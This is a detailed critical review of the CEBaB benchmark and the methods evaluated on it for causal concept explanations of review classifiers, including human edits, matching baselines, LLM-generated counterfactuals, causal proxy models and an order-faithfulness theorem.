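Abraham and colleagues call two texts an *edit pair* if they come from the same original and their labels differ for only one aspect. One of the texts can be the original, or both can be edits. For example, if one worker edits a review to praise the food and another removes all mention of the food, the two edited texts form a pair for the change in the food label from positive to unknown.

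All versions of a review are in the same split (training, development or test), so no model is trained on another version of a test review. The inclusive training set contains all 11,728 training texts, while the exclusive one contains 1,755, one version of each review. The inclusive set has versions of the same review that differ only in their description of the food, for example, so a classifier trained on it could learn directly how the food affects the rating. The exclusive set prevents this and is closer to ordinary training data, so Abraham and colleagues used it to train the classifiers they wanted to explain.

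They also moved a whole family into the training data if any of its texts lacked a majority rating. Every test review therefore has a clear rating, but the test set includes only reviews that were easy to rate in every version.

### How well the edits reached their goals

Abraham and colleagues report that 99% of the aspect edits have a majority label that matches the editor's goal, and that 88% of all texts have a majority star rating. They measured the size of each edit as the number of changed characters divided by the length of the longer text. The sizes cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, so many edits replaced, added or removed most of a review. Some of these large edits are unavoidable in short texts, because removing what a two-sentence review says about food can remove most of the review.

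The 99% figure looks too high. Among the first sixteen reviews in the published training data, 15 of the 83 edits have a majority label that differs from the goal, or have no majority. In most of these, the worker was trying to remove mention of an aspect or to add mention of the ambiance or noise level. For example, one worker removed the details of a meal but left "I was really disappointed with the meal", and the validators still called the food negative. The rule about majority ratings may make training reviews messier than test reviews, but that hardly explains a failure rate of 18% instead of 1%. The 99% may instead be the share of aspect labels that have any majority, whether or not it matches a goal. Of the 46,653 published aspect labels, 667 have no majority, so 98.6% have one.

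Failed edits distort the measured effect less here than in the label-flipping studies, where they pull it towards zero. Abraham and colleagues form their pairs from the validators' labels rather than the editors' goals. If an edit was meant to hide the reviewer's opinion of the food but left it negative, it therefore doesn't count as a change from negative to unknown.

### Scoring an explanation against an edit

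An explanation method *M* takes a review *x* and a proposed change of concept, and returns an estimate of how the classifier's output would change. Abraham and colleagues compare this estimate with the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two texts of an edit pair, and average over the set *D* of pairs:

$$\text{Error}(M) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\tilde{x})\in D}\text{dist}\big(f(\tilde{x})-f(x),\; M(x,c')\big)$$

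Both quantities are lists with one number per class, so there are several ways to define the distance between them. Abraham and colleagues use three. For a reference effect *a* and an estimate *b*, they are

$$\text{cosine} = 1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}, \qquad \text{L2} = \|a-b\|, \qquad \text{norm difference} = \big|\,\|a\|-\|b\|\,\big|$$

where $\|a\|$ is the length of the list *a* as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

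Cosine distance compares only the directions of the estimated and reference effects. It is 0 if they shift probability between the classes in the same proportions, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposite. Norm difference compares only their sizes, and L2 distance depends on both direction and size. Suppose the reference effect is (−0.2, −0.1, +0.3). An estimate half as large, (−0.1, −0.05, +0.15), has a cosine distance of 0, an L2 distance of 0.19 and a norm difference of 0.19. An estimate with every sign reversed is wrong about every class but has a norm difference of 0, with a cosine distance of 2 and an L2 distance of 0.75.

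### A simple baseline against six methods

The baseline uses matching. To estimate how the classifier's output would change if a review described the food as bad, it randomly picks another original review that describes bad food and has the same values for the other three aspects. It then subtracts the classifier's output on the first review from its output on the second. New texts do not normally come with aspect labels, so a separate classifier predicts them. Abraham and colleagues call the chosen review an approximate counterfactual. It may differ from the first in restaurant, style and length.

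They compared this baseline with six methods:

- CONEXP is the naive comparison of averages, and gives every review the same answer.
- S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label and takes the difference.
- TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to a small step in the concept's direction within the classifier's internal activity.
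- ConceptSHAP divides the output among the concepts by averaging what each one adds to every combination of the others.
- CausaLM trains a second version of the classifier whose internal representation no longer contains the concept, and compares the outputs of the two.
- INLP also removes the concept, but does it by repeatedly projecting out the directions from which a simple classifier could detect it.

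The table gives the errors, averaged over five training runs, for BERT trained to predict ratings of one to five stars. The random explainer returns the difference between two random lists of probabilities.

| Method | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random explainer | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Matching baseline | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
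| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The baseline beat or tied every method on cosine distance and norm difference, if INLP's lead of 0.02 on cosine counts as a tie because it is smaller than INLP's variation between training runs. S-Learner did better than the baseline on L2, and it had the lowest L2 error among the methods for RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM when these predicted five classes. When the models only had to separate good reviews from bad ones, the baseline was clearly best on L2, with an error of 0.19 for BERT against 0.31 for the next best methods.

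Abraham and colleagues see in these results a need for better explanation methods. They also point out that the comparison was uneven. The baseline and S-Learner are given the direction of the change and predictions for all four aspects, CONEXP is given only the direction, and the other methods are given neither. CausaLM and INLP can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, so they were not designed to estimate the effect of changing the food from bad to good.

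The L2 scores are also hard to interpret, because a method that always estimates zero effect does well on them. For the LSTM, CausaLM has a cosine distance of 1.00 and an L2 error and norm difference of 0.76 each. The norm difference can equal the L2 error only if the estimate points the same way as the reference effect or if one of them is zero. A cosine distance of 1 rules out the same direction, so CausaLM's estimates must have been close to zero. Their L2 error was still lower than the matching baseline's 0.86 and close to S-Learner's 0.73.

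An estimate from a single matched review is realistic in size but often wrong in its details, and it scores worse on L2 than an estimate of no effect. S-Learner's regression smooths over many reviews, which probably explains why it does better on L2 and worse on size. Gat and colleagues later used the same reviews to test language model rewrites and improved forms of matching.

Matching also depends on having the right labels. Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, tested explanation methods without labels for all four aspects. They hid each aspect in turn, then each pair of aspects. Their own method compensates with extra variables computed from the text, which it makes uncorrelated with the visible aspects. For BERT with one aspect hidden, the L2 error was 1.52 for matching, 1.10 for S-Learner and 0.99 for the new method. With two hidden, S-Learner's error rose to 1.29 while matching stayed at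 1.52. The scale evidently differs from the one Abraham and colleagues used, so these errors can only be compared within the experiment. Matching looks much weaker in these comparisons, but missing labels may not be the main reason, since its error did not rise when a second aspect was hidden.

### What food and ambiance are worth

The same calculation can be done for human readers by using the majority star rating in place of the classifier's output. Abraham and colleagues computed the average effects, in stars, for people and for BERT, using BERT's most probable rating for each text.

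| Aspect | Rated by | Negative to positive | Negative to unknown | Unknown to positive | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | People | 1.84 | 1.37 | 1.02 | 2.39 |
| Food | BERT | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| Service | People | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 1.44 |
| Service | BERT | 1.42 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Ambiance | People | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| Ambiance | BERT | 1.27 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.29 |
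| Noise | People | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Noise | BERT | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned. Every effect has the same sign in both sets, and for the change from negative to positive, food has the largest effect and noise the smallest in both. But BERT's effect is 37% larger than the human one for ambiance (1.27 against 0.93) and 45% larger for service, which may mean that BERT gives too much weight to both.

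The last column is a reason to hesitate. Going from bad food to no mention of food and then to good food is the same overall change as going from bad to good directly. For any one review with a rating *r* for each version,

$$r_{\text{pos}}-r_{\text{neg}} = (r_{\text{unk}}-r_{\text{neg}})+(r_{\text{pos}}-r_{\text{unk}})$$

because the rating of the middle version cancels out. The equation also holds for the averages, as long as all three are taken over the same reviews and the same versions of them. In the human ratings for food, the two steps add up to 1.37 + 1.02 = 2.39 stars, while the direct change is worth 1.84. The three averages must therefore come from different sets of reviews.

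The number of pairs confirms this. For food, there are 898 negative-positive pairs, 1,316 negative-unknown pairs and 1,291 positive-unknown pairs. For noise, the counts are 1,145, 208 and 260. An invented example shows why the effects of the two steps may not add up to the direct effect. Suppose the versions of one review get one star with bad food, three with no mention of food and four with good food. A second review gets two stars with bad food and three with good food, and has no version that leaves food out. The direct effect averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2 stars. Only the first review has the versions needed to measure the two steps, which are 2 stars from bad food to no mention and 1 star from no mention to good food, for a total of 3.

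BERT's averages come much closer to adding up, with gaps of at most 0.08 stars. To the extent that BERT rates reviews as people do, the uneven mix of reviews should affect both sets of averages similarly if they come from the same pairs. So they probably come from different pairs. The human averages use the whole dataset, and BERT's may use only the test reviews, as the error scores do. If so, some of the 0.34-star difference for ambiance may come from the choice of reviews. Computing both sets of effects on the same complete triples would show whether it does.

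The same problem affects comparisons between columns. Compared with reviews that don't mention food, human ratings are 1.37 stars lower when the food is bad and 1.02 stars higher when it is good. These two numbers come from different reviews, so the difference in size may be due more to the reviews than to the food.

### One edit in place of all possible edits

The individual effect is defined as an average over possible wordings, but *CEBaB* usually has only one. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), which trains a copy of a classifier to imitate its behaviour on edited reviews, therefore lists human edits and sampled reviews as two kinds of "approximate counterfactuals". Gao and Chen use the same phrase for the human edits. The human edits, used as the reference, are still much closer to the original reviews than the sampled reviews used as the baseline.

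To see what a single edit does to the scores, write the classifier's output on it as *m* + *e*, where *m* is the average output over all acceptable edits and *e* is the deviation of this one. If the deviations average out to zero, have a mean squared size of σ² and are unrelated to the explanation's own errors, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(\tilde{x})-f(x)-M\|^2 = \|m-f(x)-M\|^2+\sigma^2$$

A perfect explanation, which returns *m* − *f(x)*, still has an expected squared error of σ². This noise adds the same amount to every method's expected squared error, so it doesn't change their ranking. That is only roughly true for the unsquared distances that *CEBaB* uses. A second editor as good as the first would have an expected squared error of 2σ², because the deviations of both edits count. An explanation that produces one excellent edit would therefore score worse than one that predicts the average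 outcome well. If σ² were 0.09, the typical distance would be about 0.42 for the second editor and 0.30 for the perfect explanation.

*CEBaB* contains the data needed to estimate σ². In 176 cases, it has two edits of the same review with the same goal, presumably by different workers. Abraham and colleagues compare the ratings of these edits in an appendix. In 132 of the pairs, both edits have a majority rating, and the two ratings mostly differ by at most one star. The averages of the five individual ratings usually differ only slightly. They conclude that the editing is somewhat noisy but that this has no major impact on the final rating.

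That conclusion is fair for average effects. If the effect measured on a single pair were typically off by a whole star, the average over 500 independent pairs would be off by only about 0.04 stars. But a one-star error is large for a single review. It is larger than nine of the twelve average effects in the human ratings, and Abraham and colleagues' main error measure is built on single reviews. The comparison also leaves out the 44 pairs in which at least one edit had no majority rating, where the wording may have been least clear.

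One case in the published data shows how much two edits with the same goal can differ. The original review begins "Good food but service needs some tweaking", and the goal was to make it positive about noise. One edit ends with "Quiet and intimate." and received a median rating of four stars. The other says that "service and noise control needs some tweaking", which the validators read as a complaint about noise, and received a median rating of three stars.

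The appendix compares only human ratings of the double edits, not classifier outputs. Scoring explanations depends on the classifier's outputs, and BERT can give different probabilities to two texts that people rate alike. Running the classifiers on the 176 pairs would give a direct estimate of σ² and show what score a second human editor would get. Without that estimate, it is unclear how much of the matching baseline's error of 0.81 is real and how much comes from the reference.

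### Changes that the labels miss

Unlike noise of this kind, habits that editors share do not average out. The labels should help detect some of these habits, because the two texts in an edit pair are supposed to differ in only one aspect. Abraham and colleagues write that validators labelled every text for every aspect, but the published data suggest that validators checked only the aspect the editor was asked to change, and that the edited text kept the original's labels for the other aspects.

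Two edits with identical wording have different noise labels. One worker had to hide the ambiance in a review of a loud restaurant, and another had to hide the noise. Both wrote "No host to welcome us. Very unorganized with staff and order." The noise label is correctly "unknown" for the noise edit but still "negative" for the ambiance edit, although the text no longer mentions noise. In all 83 edits of the first sixteen reviews, aspects the worker wasn't asked to edit have the same labels as in the original. The notes that Abraham and colleagues published with the data also describe each aspect label as one "for the editing aspect".

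Some labels are missing. The first review in the dataset, a complaint about an overbooked restaurant, has no label for food or ambiance, and 5,548 of the 15,089 texts have no label for noise.

As a result, an edit meant to change one aspect can also change another unnoticed. One five-star original praises the food and the service as always consistent. To make the service negative, an editor wrote that the quality of both "is always consistently bad". The median rating fell to one star, but the food label is still "positive". In the reference, service alone accounts for the four-star drop. An explanation that correctly separated the effects of service and food would be marked wrong.

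Most of the edits are cleaner than this one, and many only swap an adjective or add a sentence. But an editor who makes one aspect worse may carelessly make another worse too, and is unlikely to improve it by accident. Such mistakes therefore inflate the reference effects, probably most for aspects that reviewers tend to mention together with the food.

Properties outside the four aspects have no labels. One edit changed "this is a HOTEL restaurant" to "this is an extremely loud restaurant", which added the noise but also removed the mention of a hotel, and the majority rating fell from three stars to one. In another pair, the texts describe the service differently, but one also has "quiet" where the other has "quite" in describing the ambiance, a spelling difference unrelated to the service. Hiding an aspect usually makes a review shorter, and adding one makes it longer, so if a classifier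 responds to length, the reference effect will include some of that response.

The most important unlabelled property is the diner's overall verdict. Two edits of a review of a place called Shorebreak differ only in one verb. "We hated our afternoon" got one star and "We loved our afternoon" got five. By majority vote, the first is negative about the ambiance (three validators against two) and the second doesn't mention it, so the two texts count as an edit pair for ambiance. The pair's measured effect is four stars, compared with an average of 0.91 for this change in ambiance, but very little of the four-star difference can be due to ambiance.

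It is not always clear whether an edit should also change the review's verdict. Abraham and colleagues describe the task both as writing the review that would have followed if one aspect of the *visit* had been different and as keeping all other properties of the *text* constant. A diner who had bad food would probably not have loved the lunch, so the first description allows the verdict to change with the food and leads to a total effect. The second holds the verdict constant and comes closer to a direct effect.

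When asked to change how a review described the food, some CEBaB editors also changed the diners' overall opinion, while others left it alone. One editor who had to make the food bad changed the review's opening from "We loved our lunch at Chops" to "We hated our lunch at Chops". Another turned mediocre food into fantastic food but kept the remark that the diners were "not planning to come back anytime soon". The average effect of food therefore mixes the effect of changing the food alone with the effect of changing the overall opinion too, in unknown proportions.

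The value "unknown" adds a further complication because it describes what the diner wrote rather than what happened. A diner who doesn't mention a terrible meal may still give the restaurant a bad verdict. Keeping the verdict is therefore the more natural choice when an edit changes a value to "unknown", but the Shorebreak edit changes the verdict.

Abraham and colleagues tested for individual editing habits by training RoBERTa to recognise which worker had written a text. It was right 27% of the time among the five most productive workers and 11% among the top fifteen, compared with 16% and 7% for random guessing. They conclude that individual style leaves only a limited trace. However, the test cannot detect habits that all editors share. If every worker described bad service more bluntly than real diners do, this would not help RoBERTa tell the workers apart, but their bluntness would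 still distort every measured effect of service. Training a classifier to tell edits from original reviews would be a better test, ideally on texts of similar length and sentiment.

CEBaB's creators know of no errors or noise in the dataset, but they write in its datasheet that it is "safe to assume that such things exist". Toker and colleagues object more fundamentally that a person's edit never results from an actual change in the process that produced the text, so they built a benchmark without human editors.

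## Model rewrites scored against human edits: Gat and colleagues

CEBaB's human edits can also be used to grade language models that edit the same reviews, as Gat and colleagues did in 2023. ChatGPT and a small model trained for the job came much closer to the human reference than any method that searches for an existing review. But the scores measure errors on single reviews, and a model that does well on those can still get an average effect wrong.

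### From a causal graph to a prompt

A researcher first uses knowledge of the subject to draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The rewriter has to preserve the variables that the graph identifies as confounders, and also the mediators if the researcher wants the direct effect.

In the graph for CEBaB, an unobserved state of the world influences food, service, ambiance and noise, and these four aspects influence both the text and its star rating. A rewriter who changes the service must therefore preserve the other three aspects but not the rating, which depends on the service. The prompt specifies which aspect the language model should change and which it should hold fixed. As before, the estimated effect is the difference between the explained model's two outputs.

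CEBaB's graph has no arrows between the four aspects, so Gat and colleagues used a patient's message to a doctor to show how mediators work. The patient has a bad cough, a sore throat and a dulled sense of taste, and in this example's graph a bad cough can cause a sore throat. For the cough's direct effect, they told GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep the other two symptoms, and it changed only the description of the cough. For the total effect, they told it to keep the loss of taste and mentioned that a cough could affect the throat. One rewrite left the sore throat almost as it was, and another made it clearly milder.

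Either could be right for a particular patient. But the average total effect depends on how often a milder cough goes with a milder sore throat, which the prompt doesn't specify. Gat and colleagues concede that a language model may get this probability wrong and suggest weighting the rewrites to correct for this. Without such a correction, generating more rewrites only gives a more precise estimate of the model's own probability.

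### Three rewriters and a search method

Gat and colleagues tested three ways of generating rewrites. Two used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), prompted with either the instruction alone (zero-shot) or the instruction and three human edits of the relevant aspect (few-shot). The third used T5, a much smaller language model, which they trained on CEBaB's pairs of original and human-edited reviews.

ChatGPT took about 245 seconds to produce one rewrite for each of 100 reviews, so Gat and colleagues also developed a faster matching method, which took 0.27 seconds and needs ChatGPT only for training. A neural network turns each review into a vector, and the method picks the review with the desired aspect value whose vector is most similar to the original's. The network learns to place four kinds of text at increasing distances from a review: ChatGPT edits that change the right aspect, real reviews with the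 right aspect values, ChatGPT edits that change a wrong aspect, and all other reviews.

They used these methods to explain five models that rate reviews from one to five stars. DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the original reviews, while two chat versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, were prompted. CEBaB's four aspects allow six changes each, for a total of 24 concept changes. The table gives the estimation error averaged over these changes, the five models and CEBaB's three distances.

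| Method | One counterfactual | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, few-shot | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

In the original CEBaB experiments, no method clearly beat matching on predicted aspects on all three distances. For BERT, Gat and colleagues found that this baseline had L2, cosine and norm errors of 0.81, 0.58 and 0.45. Abraham and colleagues had found almost the same errors, so the two sets of results are roughly comparable. Zero-shot ChatGPT's errors were 0.47, 0.35 and 0.25, far lower than those of any of the six earlier methods, and its prompt contained none of the human edits.

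Some of this advantage arises because an individual effect is defined for a single diner, restaurant and way of writing. A rewrite keeps most of these, which a matched review rarely does. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool of candidates, the error of learned matching fell to 0.09 because the network usually selected the reference text or one close to it.

### What averaging ten rewrites removes

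Averaging ten counterfactuals helped every method. It lowered the error by 14% for T5, 9% for zero-shot ChatGPT and 18% for random reviews. The size of the gain also gives a rough idea of what kind of errors ChatGPT makes. Suppose that part of the error differs from one rewrite of a review to the next, with a mean squared size of *s*², while the rest is the same for every rewrite of that review, with a mean squared size of *A*. With *K* rewrites,

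$$\text{mean squared error} = A + \frac{s^2}{K}$$

Averaged over the five explained models, zero-shot ChatGPT's L2 error was 0.418 with one rewrite and 0.374 with ten. Treating these as root-mean-square errors, which is only approximately right, gives *s*² ≈ 0.039 and *A* ≈ 0.136. Even with unlimited rewrites, the error would be about 0.37, so more than three quarters of the squared error with one rewrite does not come from random variation between rewrites.

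The remaining error has several possible sources. The human editor chose one wording out of many, which adds noise to the reference. ChatGPT may misread a particular review in the same way every time. It may also introduce unintended changes across all reviews, such as smoother prose. Only the changes common to all reviews matter much for an average effect over many reviews, and the benchmark scores don't measure their size.

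### Why the editor trained on human edits came first

T5 beat ChatGPT despite being far smaller. Gat and colleagues conclude that anyone who has pairs of original texts and human edits should train a small model on them. That is sound advice for scoring well on CEBaB, but it is less clear that T5's edits are better.

T5 may have learned the task itself, such as how to remove all mention of the food without touching the service. It may also have learned the editing habits of CEBaB's workers, such as changing the diner's overall verdict along with the food. If T5 picks up this habit and the workers who edited the test reviews share it, both T5's estimated effect of food and the reference will include the effect of the new verdict. ChatGPT would then lose points for keeping the verdict, even where that was the more faithful edit. Keeping all versions of a review in the same split doesn't prevent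 this, because workers can repeat the habit across different reviews.

The gain from few-shot prompting is ambiguous for the same reason, since the examples in the prompt are human edits too. Toker and colleagues argue that any evaluation against human edits measures how well a model mimics human editing rather than how well it estimates causal effects. They point out that people and language models both change as little of the text as possible, and that this is easy to imitate in short, simple reviews. Matching beat rewriting on their own benchmark, which uses texts regenerated from a known causal model.

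Imitation could easily account for the 0.04 difference between T5 and zero-shot ChatGPT. It explains the 0.20 difference between ChatGPT and learned matching less fully, because an individual effect requires keeping the diner's style and circumstances.

Two further scores would help show whether T5 is a better editor or only imitates the workers. One is the score of a second human editor, which CEBaB's 176 double edits would provide. If T5 came closer to the reference than a second person did, that would suggest it had learned the workers' typical edit, since a single person's edit also contains individual quirks. The other is T5's score against edits by people given different instructions, such as to leave the overall verdict alone. T5 should keep most of its lead on those edits if it is a better editor, and lose it if it is an imitator.

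### Human edits as training data for explainers

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* raises the same question for causal proxy models, which are copies of the explained classifier trained to predict what it would output if a concept changed. In the simpler of two versions, the copy receives the original review and a special token for a change such as "service becomes negative", and it is trained to match the classifier's output on a counterfactual version of the review. The other version signals the change by replacing part of the copy's internal activity with its activity on a review that already has the new concept value. Once trained, a proxy model can explain a new review without edited text.

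The researchers compared CEBaB's human edits (19,684 pairs) with original reviews sampled as in CEBaB's matching baseline (74,574 pairs) as sources of counterfactual versions for training. They also gave GPT-3 examples from one source or the other and had it generate rewrites, and they added both kinds of data to S-Learner, the regression on aspect labels. All scores use human edits as the reference.

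| Method and explained model | Sampled reviews: L2, cosine, norm | Human edits: L2, cosine, norm |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy model with token, BERT | 0.63, 0.46, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.24 |
| S-Learner, BERT | 0.74, 0.63, 0.53 | 0.73, 0.60, 0.52 |
| GPT-3 rewrites, LSTM | 0.76, 0.57, 0.41 | 0.49, 0.44, 0.30 |

Human edits gave the proxy model much lower errors with about a quarter as many pairs, so the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement. S-Learner barely improved, probably because it reduces every text to its four aspect labels and can't use the close resemblance between an edit and its original. GPT-3 improved a lot, at least partly because human edits avoid examples that pair a review with an unrelated one, which lead it to write a new review instead of editing the old one.

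*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* concludes that explanations depend on the quality of the counterfactuals used for training. That is plausible, but the comparison can't separate quality from resemblance to the test data. The proxy model is an especially clear example because it writes no text. It learns to predict how the classifier's output changes after a CEBaB worker edits a review, including the effect of anything else the worker usually changes, and is then tested on the same task.

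### Order-faithfulness and its theorem

Gat and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for counterfactual texts. It concerns order-faithfulness, the requirement that an explanation rank concept changes in the same order as their true effects. Someone checking a hiring model, for example, needs to know whether gender matters more to it than experience. If *S* is the explanation's estimate of an average effect, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are any two concept changes, the requirement is

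$$\mathbb{E}[S(C_1)] > \mathbb{E}[S(C_2)] \iff \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_1) > \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_2)$$

Ordering effects correctly is a weaker requirement than accuracy, because an explanation that doubles every effect would still meet it. Toker and colleagues later turned this requirement into a score for single texts by counting how often an explanation puts two concept changes in the right order for a given class.

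The theorem has two parts. The first states that explanations based on approximated counterfactuals are always order-faithful. The proof is short. Let $x^*$ be the true counterfactual and $\tilde{x}$ the approximation. Gat and colleagues define an approximated counterfactual by

$$f(\tilde{x}) = f(x^*) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = 0$$

When Gat and colleagues average over texts, the expected value of ε drops out and the expected estimate equals the true average effect. The expected estimates therefore have the same order as the true effects.

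The second part concerns explanations that use only the texts, the explained model's outputs and the concept labels. For any such method, there is a case that defeats it. Suppose a concept always occurs together with a hidden companion, and a classifier gives a bonus for the concept and an equal penalty for the companion. On natural texts, the two cancel out, so the data look exactly as they would without either. But an edit that removes only the concept takes away the bonus and leaves the penalty, which can reverse the order of two effects. The method can't detect this because its data haven't changed. (In the published proof, the bonus and the penalty have the wrong signs, which makes the larger effect larger still. Swapping the signs repairs the proof.)

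The comparison between the two parts is uneven because the second considers the worst possible case for methods, while the first assumes that rewrites are right on average. The whole proof depends on that assumption, $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = 0$, which is part of the definition, so the theorem doesn't show whether ChatGPT's rewrites meet it. Matched reviews don't automatically meet it either. Picking a random review with the desired value gives, on average, the naive difference between groups, which is the kind of estimate that the second part shows can fail.

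Whether the assumption holds also depends on the model being explained, since ε is a difference between that model's outputs. Gat and colleagues rightly call their method model-agnostic, because the same rewrites can be used to explain any classifier. But the guarantee still depends on the classifier, because a recurring unintended change in the rewrites may have no effect on one classifier's outputs and yet bias the estimates for another.

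### How a biased rewriter breaks the guarantee

Now suppose the error has an average of *b*(*C*) for concept change *C*, instead of zero. If the researcher rewrites each text once and compares it with the original,

$$\mathbb{E}[S(C)] = \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C) + b(C)$$

and if $C_1$ has the larger true effect, the ranking is wrong whenever

$$b(C_2) - b(C_1) > \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_1) - \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_2)$$

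For example, suppose better service raises a classifier's predicted rating by 0.30 stars and better ambiance raises it by 0.25. Suppose also that a rewriter changes nothing else when it improves the service, but tends to praise the food a little more when it improves the ambiance, which adds another 0.10 stars. The measured effect of ambiance would then be 0.35 stars, and ambiance would wrongly rank above service. Using more reviews would increase confidence in this ranking without correcting it.

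A habit that adds the same amount to every rewrite's score doesn't change the order of the effects. But people often rank concepts by the size of their effects regardless of sign, and even a uniform habit can change that ranking. If every rewrite gains 0.10, true effects of +0.20 and −0.25 become +0.30 and −0.15, so the smaller effect looks twice as large as the other.

The formula that Gat and colleagues give for the average effect offers some protection, because it uses rewrites in both directions. It rewrites texts with the old value to have the new one, texts with the new value to have the old one, and all other texts both ways. Let *p* and *p′* be the shares of texts that already have the old and the new value, and let $b_{\text{old}}$ and $b_{\text{new}}$ be the average errors of rewrites towards each value. If these errors don't depend on the original text, then

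$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \mathrm{CaCE}_f + (1-p')\,b_{\text{new}} - (1-p)\,b_{\text{old}}$$

A habit that is the same in both directions, such as correcting typos, leaves an error of only (*p* − *p′*)*b*. With 60% negative reviews, 20% positive ones and *b* = 0.10, the error is 0.04, and it is zero if the two shares are equal. But if the rewriter exaggerates, making positive versions 0.10 too positive and negative versions 0.10 too negative, the errors add up to 0.12. Using both directions therefore reduces the error from some habits but not from others.

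### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

The scores in the table above are for individual effects, while the theorem is about average effects. The difference between the two matters a great deal for how to read the scores. Write the error of the rewrite of text *i* as

$$\varepsilon_i = b + r_i$$

where *b* is the consistent part and $r_i$ is a random part with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, independent from text to text. The typical (root-mean-square) error is then

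$$\text{for one text: } \sqrt{b^2 + s^2}, \qquad \text{for the mean of } n \text{ texts: } \sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

The random part of the error shrinks as the number of texts grows, but the consistent part does not. Two invented rewriters illustrate the difference. Rewriter A makes large random errors but no consistent one (*b* = 0, *s* = 0.40). Rewriter B makes smaller random errors but always polishes the text a little, and the explained model responds to that polish (*b* = 0.10, *s* = 0.10).

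| Typical error | One text | Mean of 25 texts | Mean of 400 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter A | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Rewriter B | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

B would score much better than A on a benchmark of individual effects, but A's estimate of the average effect over 400 texts is five times as accurate. If the true average were 0.05, A's estimate would be close to 0.05, while B's would be about 0.15, with a narrow confidence interval. Audits of reward models usually report means over many responses, so they have the same problem as B if their rewriter consistently errs in one direction.

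Language models do have such habits, including the needless changes that Nguyen and colleagues found and GPT-4o's tendency to correct typos.

CEBaB could be used to look for consistent errors. For each of the 24 concept changes, one would average the effects measured with rewrites and subtract the average measured with human edits of the same reviews. Most of the random error would cancel out on both sides. What remains, however, is

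$$b_{\text{model}} - b_{\text{human}}$$

where each *b* is the consistent error of one kind of editor. A difference well away from zero would show that at least one of them is biased, but not which. A difference of zero could mean that neither is biased or that both share the same habit. If people and ChatGPT both make a diner's verdict harsher when the food gets worse, for example, the habit would cancel out in the comparison and remain in every estimated effect of food.

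### When GPT-4 writes the reference

Because ChatGPT's rewrites resembled human edits, Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark without human editors. It uses 4,000 tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton, which people had labelled as supporting, opposing or neutral. The concepts are the writer's age (teenage, elderly or unknown), gender (female, male or unknown) and job (farmer, professor or unknown), which gives 18 concept changes.

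Gat and colleagues left 30% of the tweets unchanged, with an unknown writer. For the rest, they chose new values for two of the three concepts and had GPT-4 edit the tweet to match. They tied these values to the tweets' stance so that a classifier could learn to use the writer's profile. GPT-4 then rewrote each of the 500 test tweets once for each of the six possible changes to its writer's profile, and these 3,000 rewrites became the reference counterfactuals.

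The method being tested used ChatGPT to rewrite tweets. Its prompt was nearly identical to the one that had produced the reference. Both asked the model to edit the tweet "to make it sound as if" someone else had written it, but the reference prompt also asked GPT-4 to label the new tweet's stance. The models being explained were RoBERTa, trained on GPT-4's stance labels, and DistilBERT, trained on the original human labels.

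| Method, one counterfactual | RoBERTa: L2, cosine, norm | DistilBERT: L2, cosine, norm |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.22, 0.74, 0.16 | 0.36, 0.65, 0.30 |
| Learned matching | 0.46, 0.84, 0.36 | 0.71, 0.74, 0.60 |
| Random tweet with the desired value | 0.57, 0.85, 0.45 | 0.85, 0.77, 0.71 |

Gat and colleagues read this as confirmation of their earlier results, but note that a model also wrote the reference. Rewriting ranks first on every distance. But matching was at a disadvantage because a tweet about abortion, for example, could only be matched with tweets about the other four subjects. A stance classifier may well respond more to that change of subject than to the change in the writer's age.

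The cosine distances give little sign that ChatGPT scored well because it and GPT-4, both from OpenAI, edit alike. Against GPT-4's edits of tweets, ChatGPT's distances were 0.74 and 0.65, not far below 1, the value for unrelated effects. Against human edits of restaurant reviews, its average was 0.31. The two related models therefore agreed much less about tweets, even with almost the same prompt, than ChatGPT and the workers did about reviews.

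Weak effects probably explain some of the disagreement. Changing the writer's job may hardly affect a stance classifier, and the direction of a tiny effect is mostly noise. This particularly affected RoBERTa because GPT-4 had labelled 65% of the tweets neutral, compared with 26% in the original labels, which weakened the link between profile and stance. Small effects also favour rewriting on L2 and norm difference, because when neither the rewrite nor the reference changes the classifier's output much, their effects must be close. A baseline that always predicts zero effect would show how much of ChatGPT's lead this explains.

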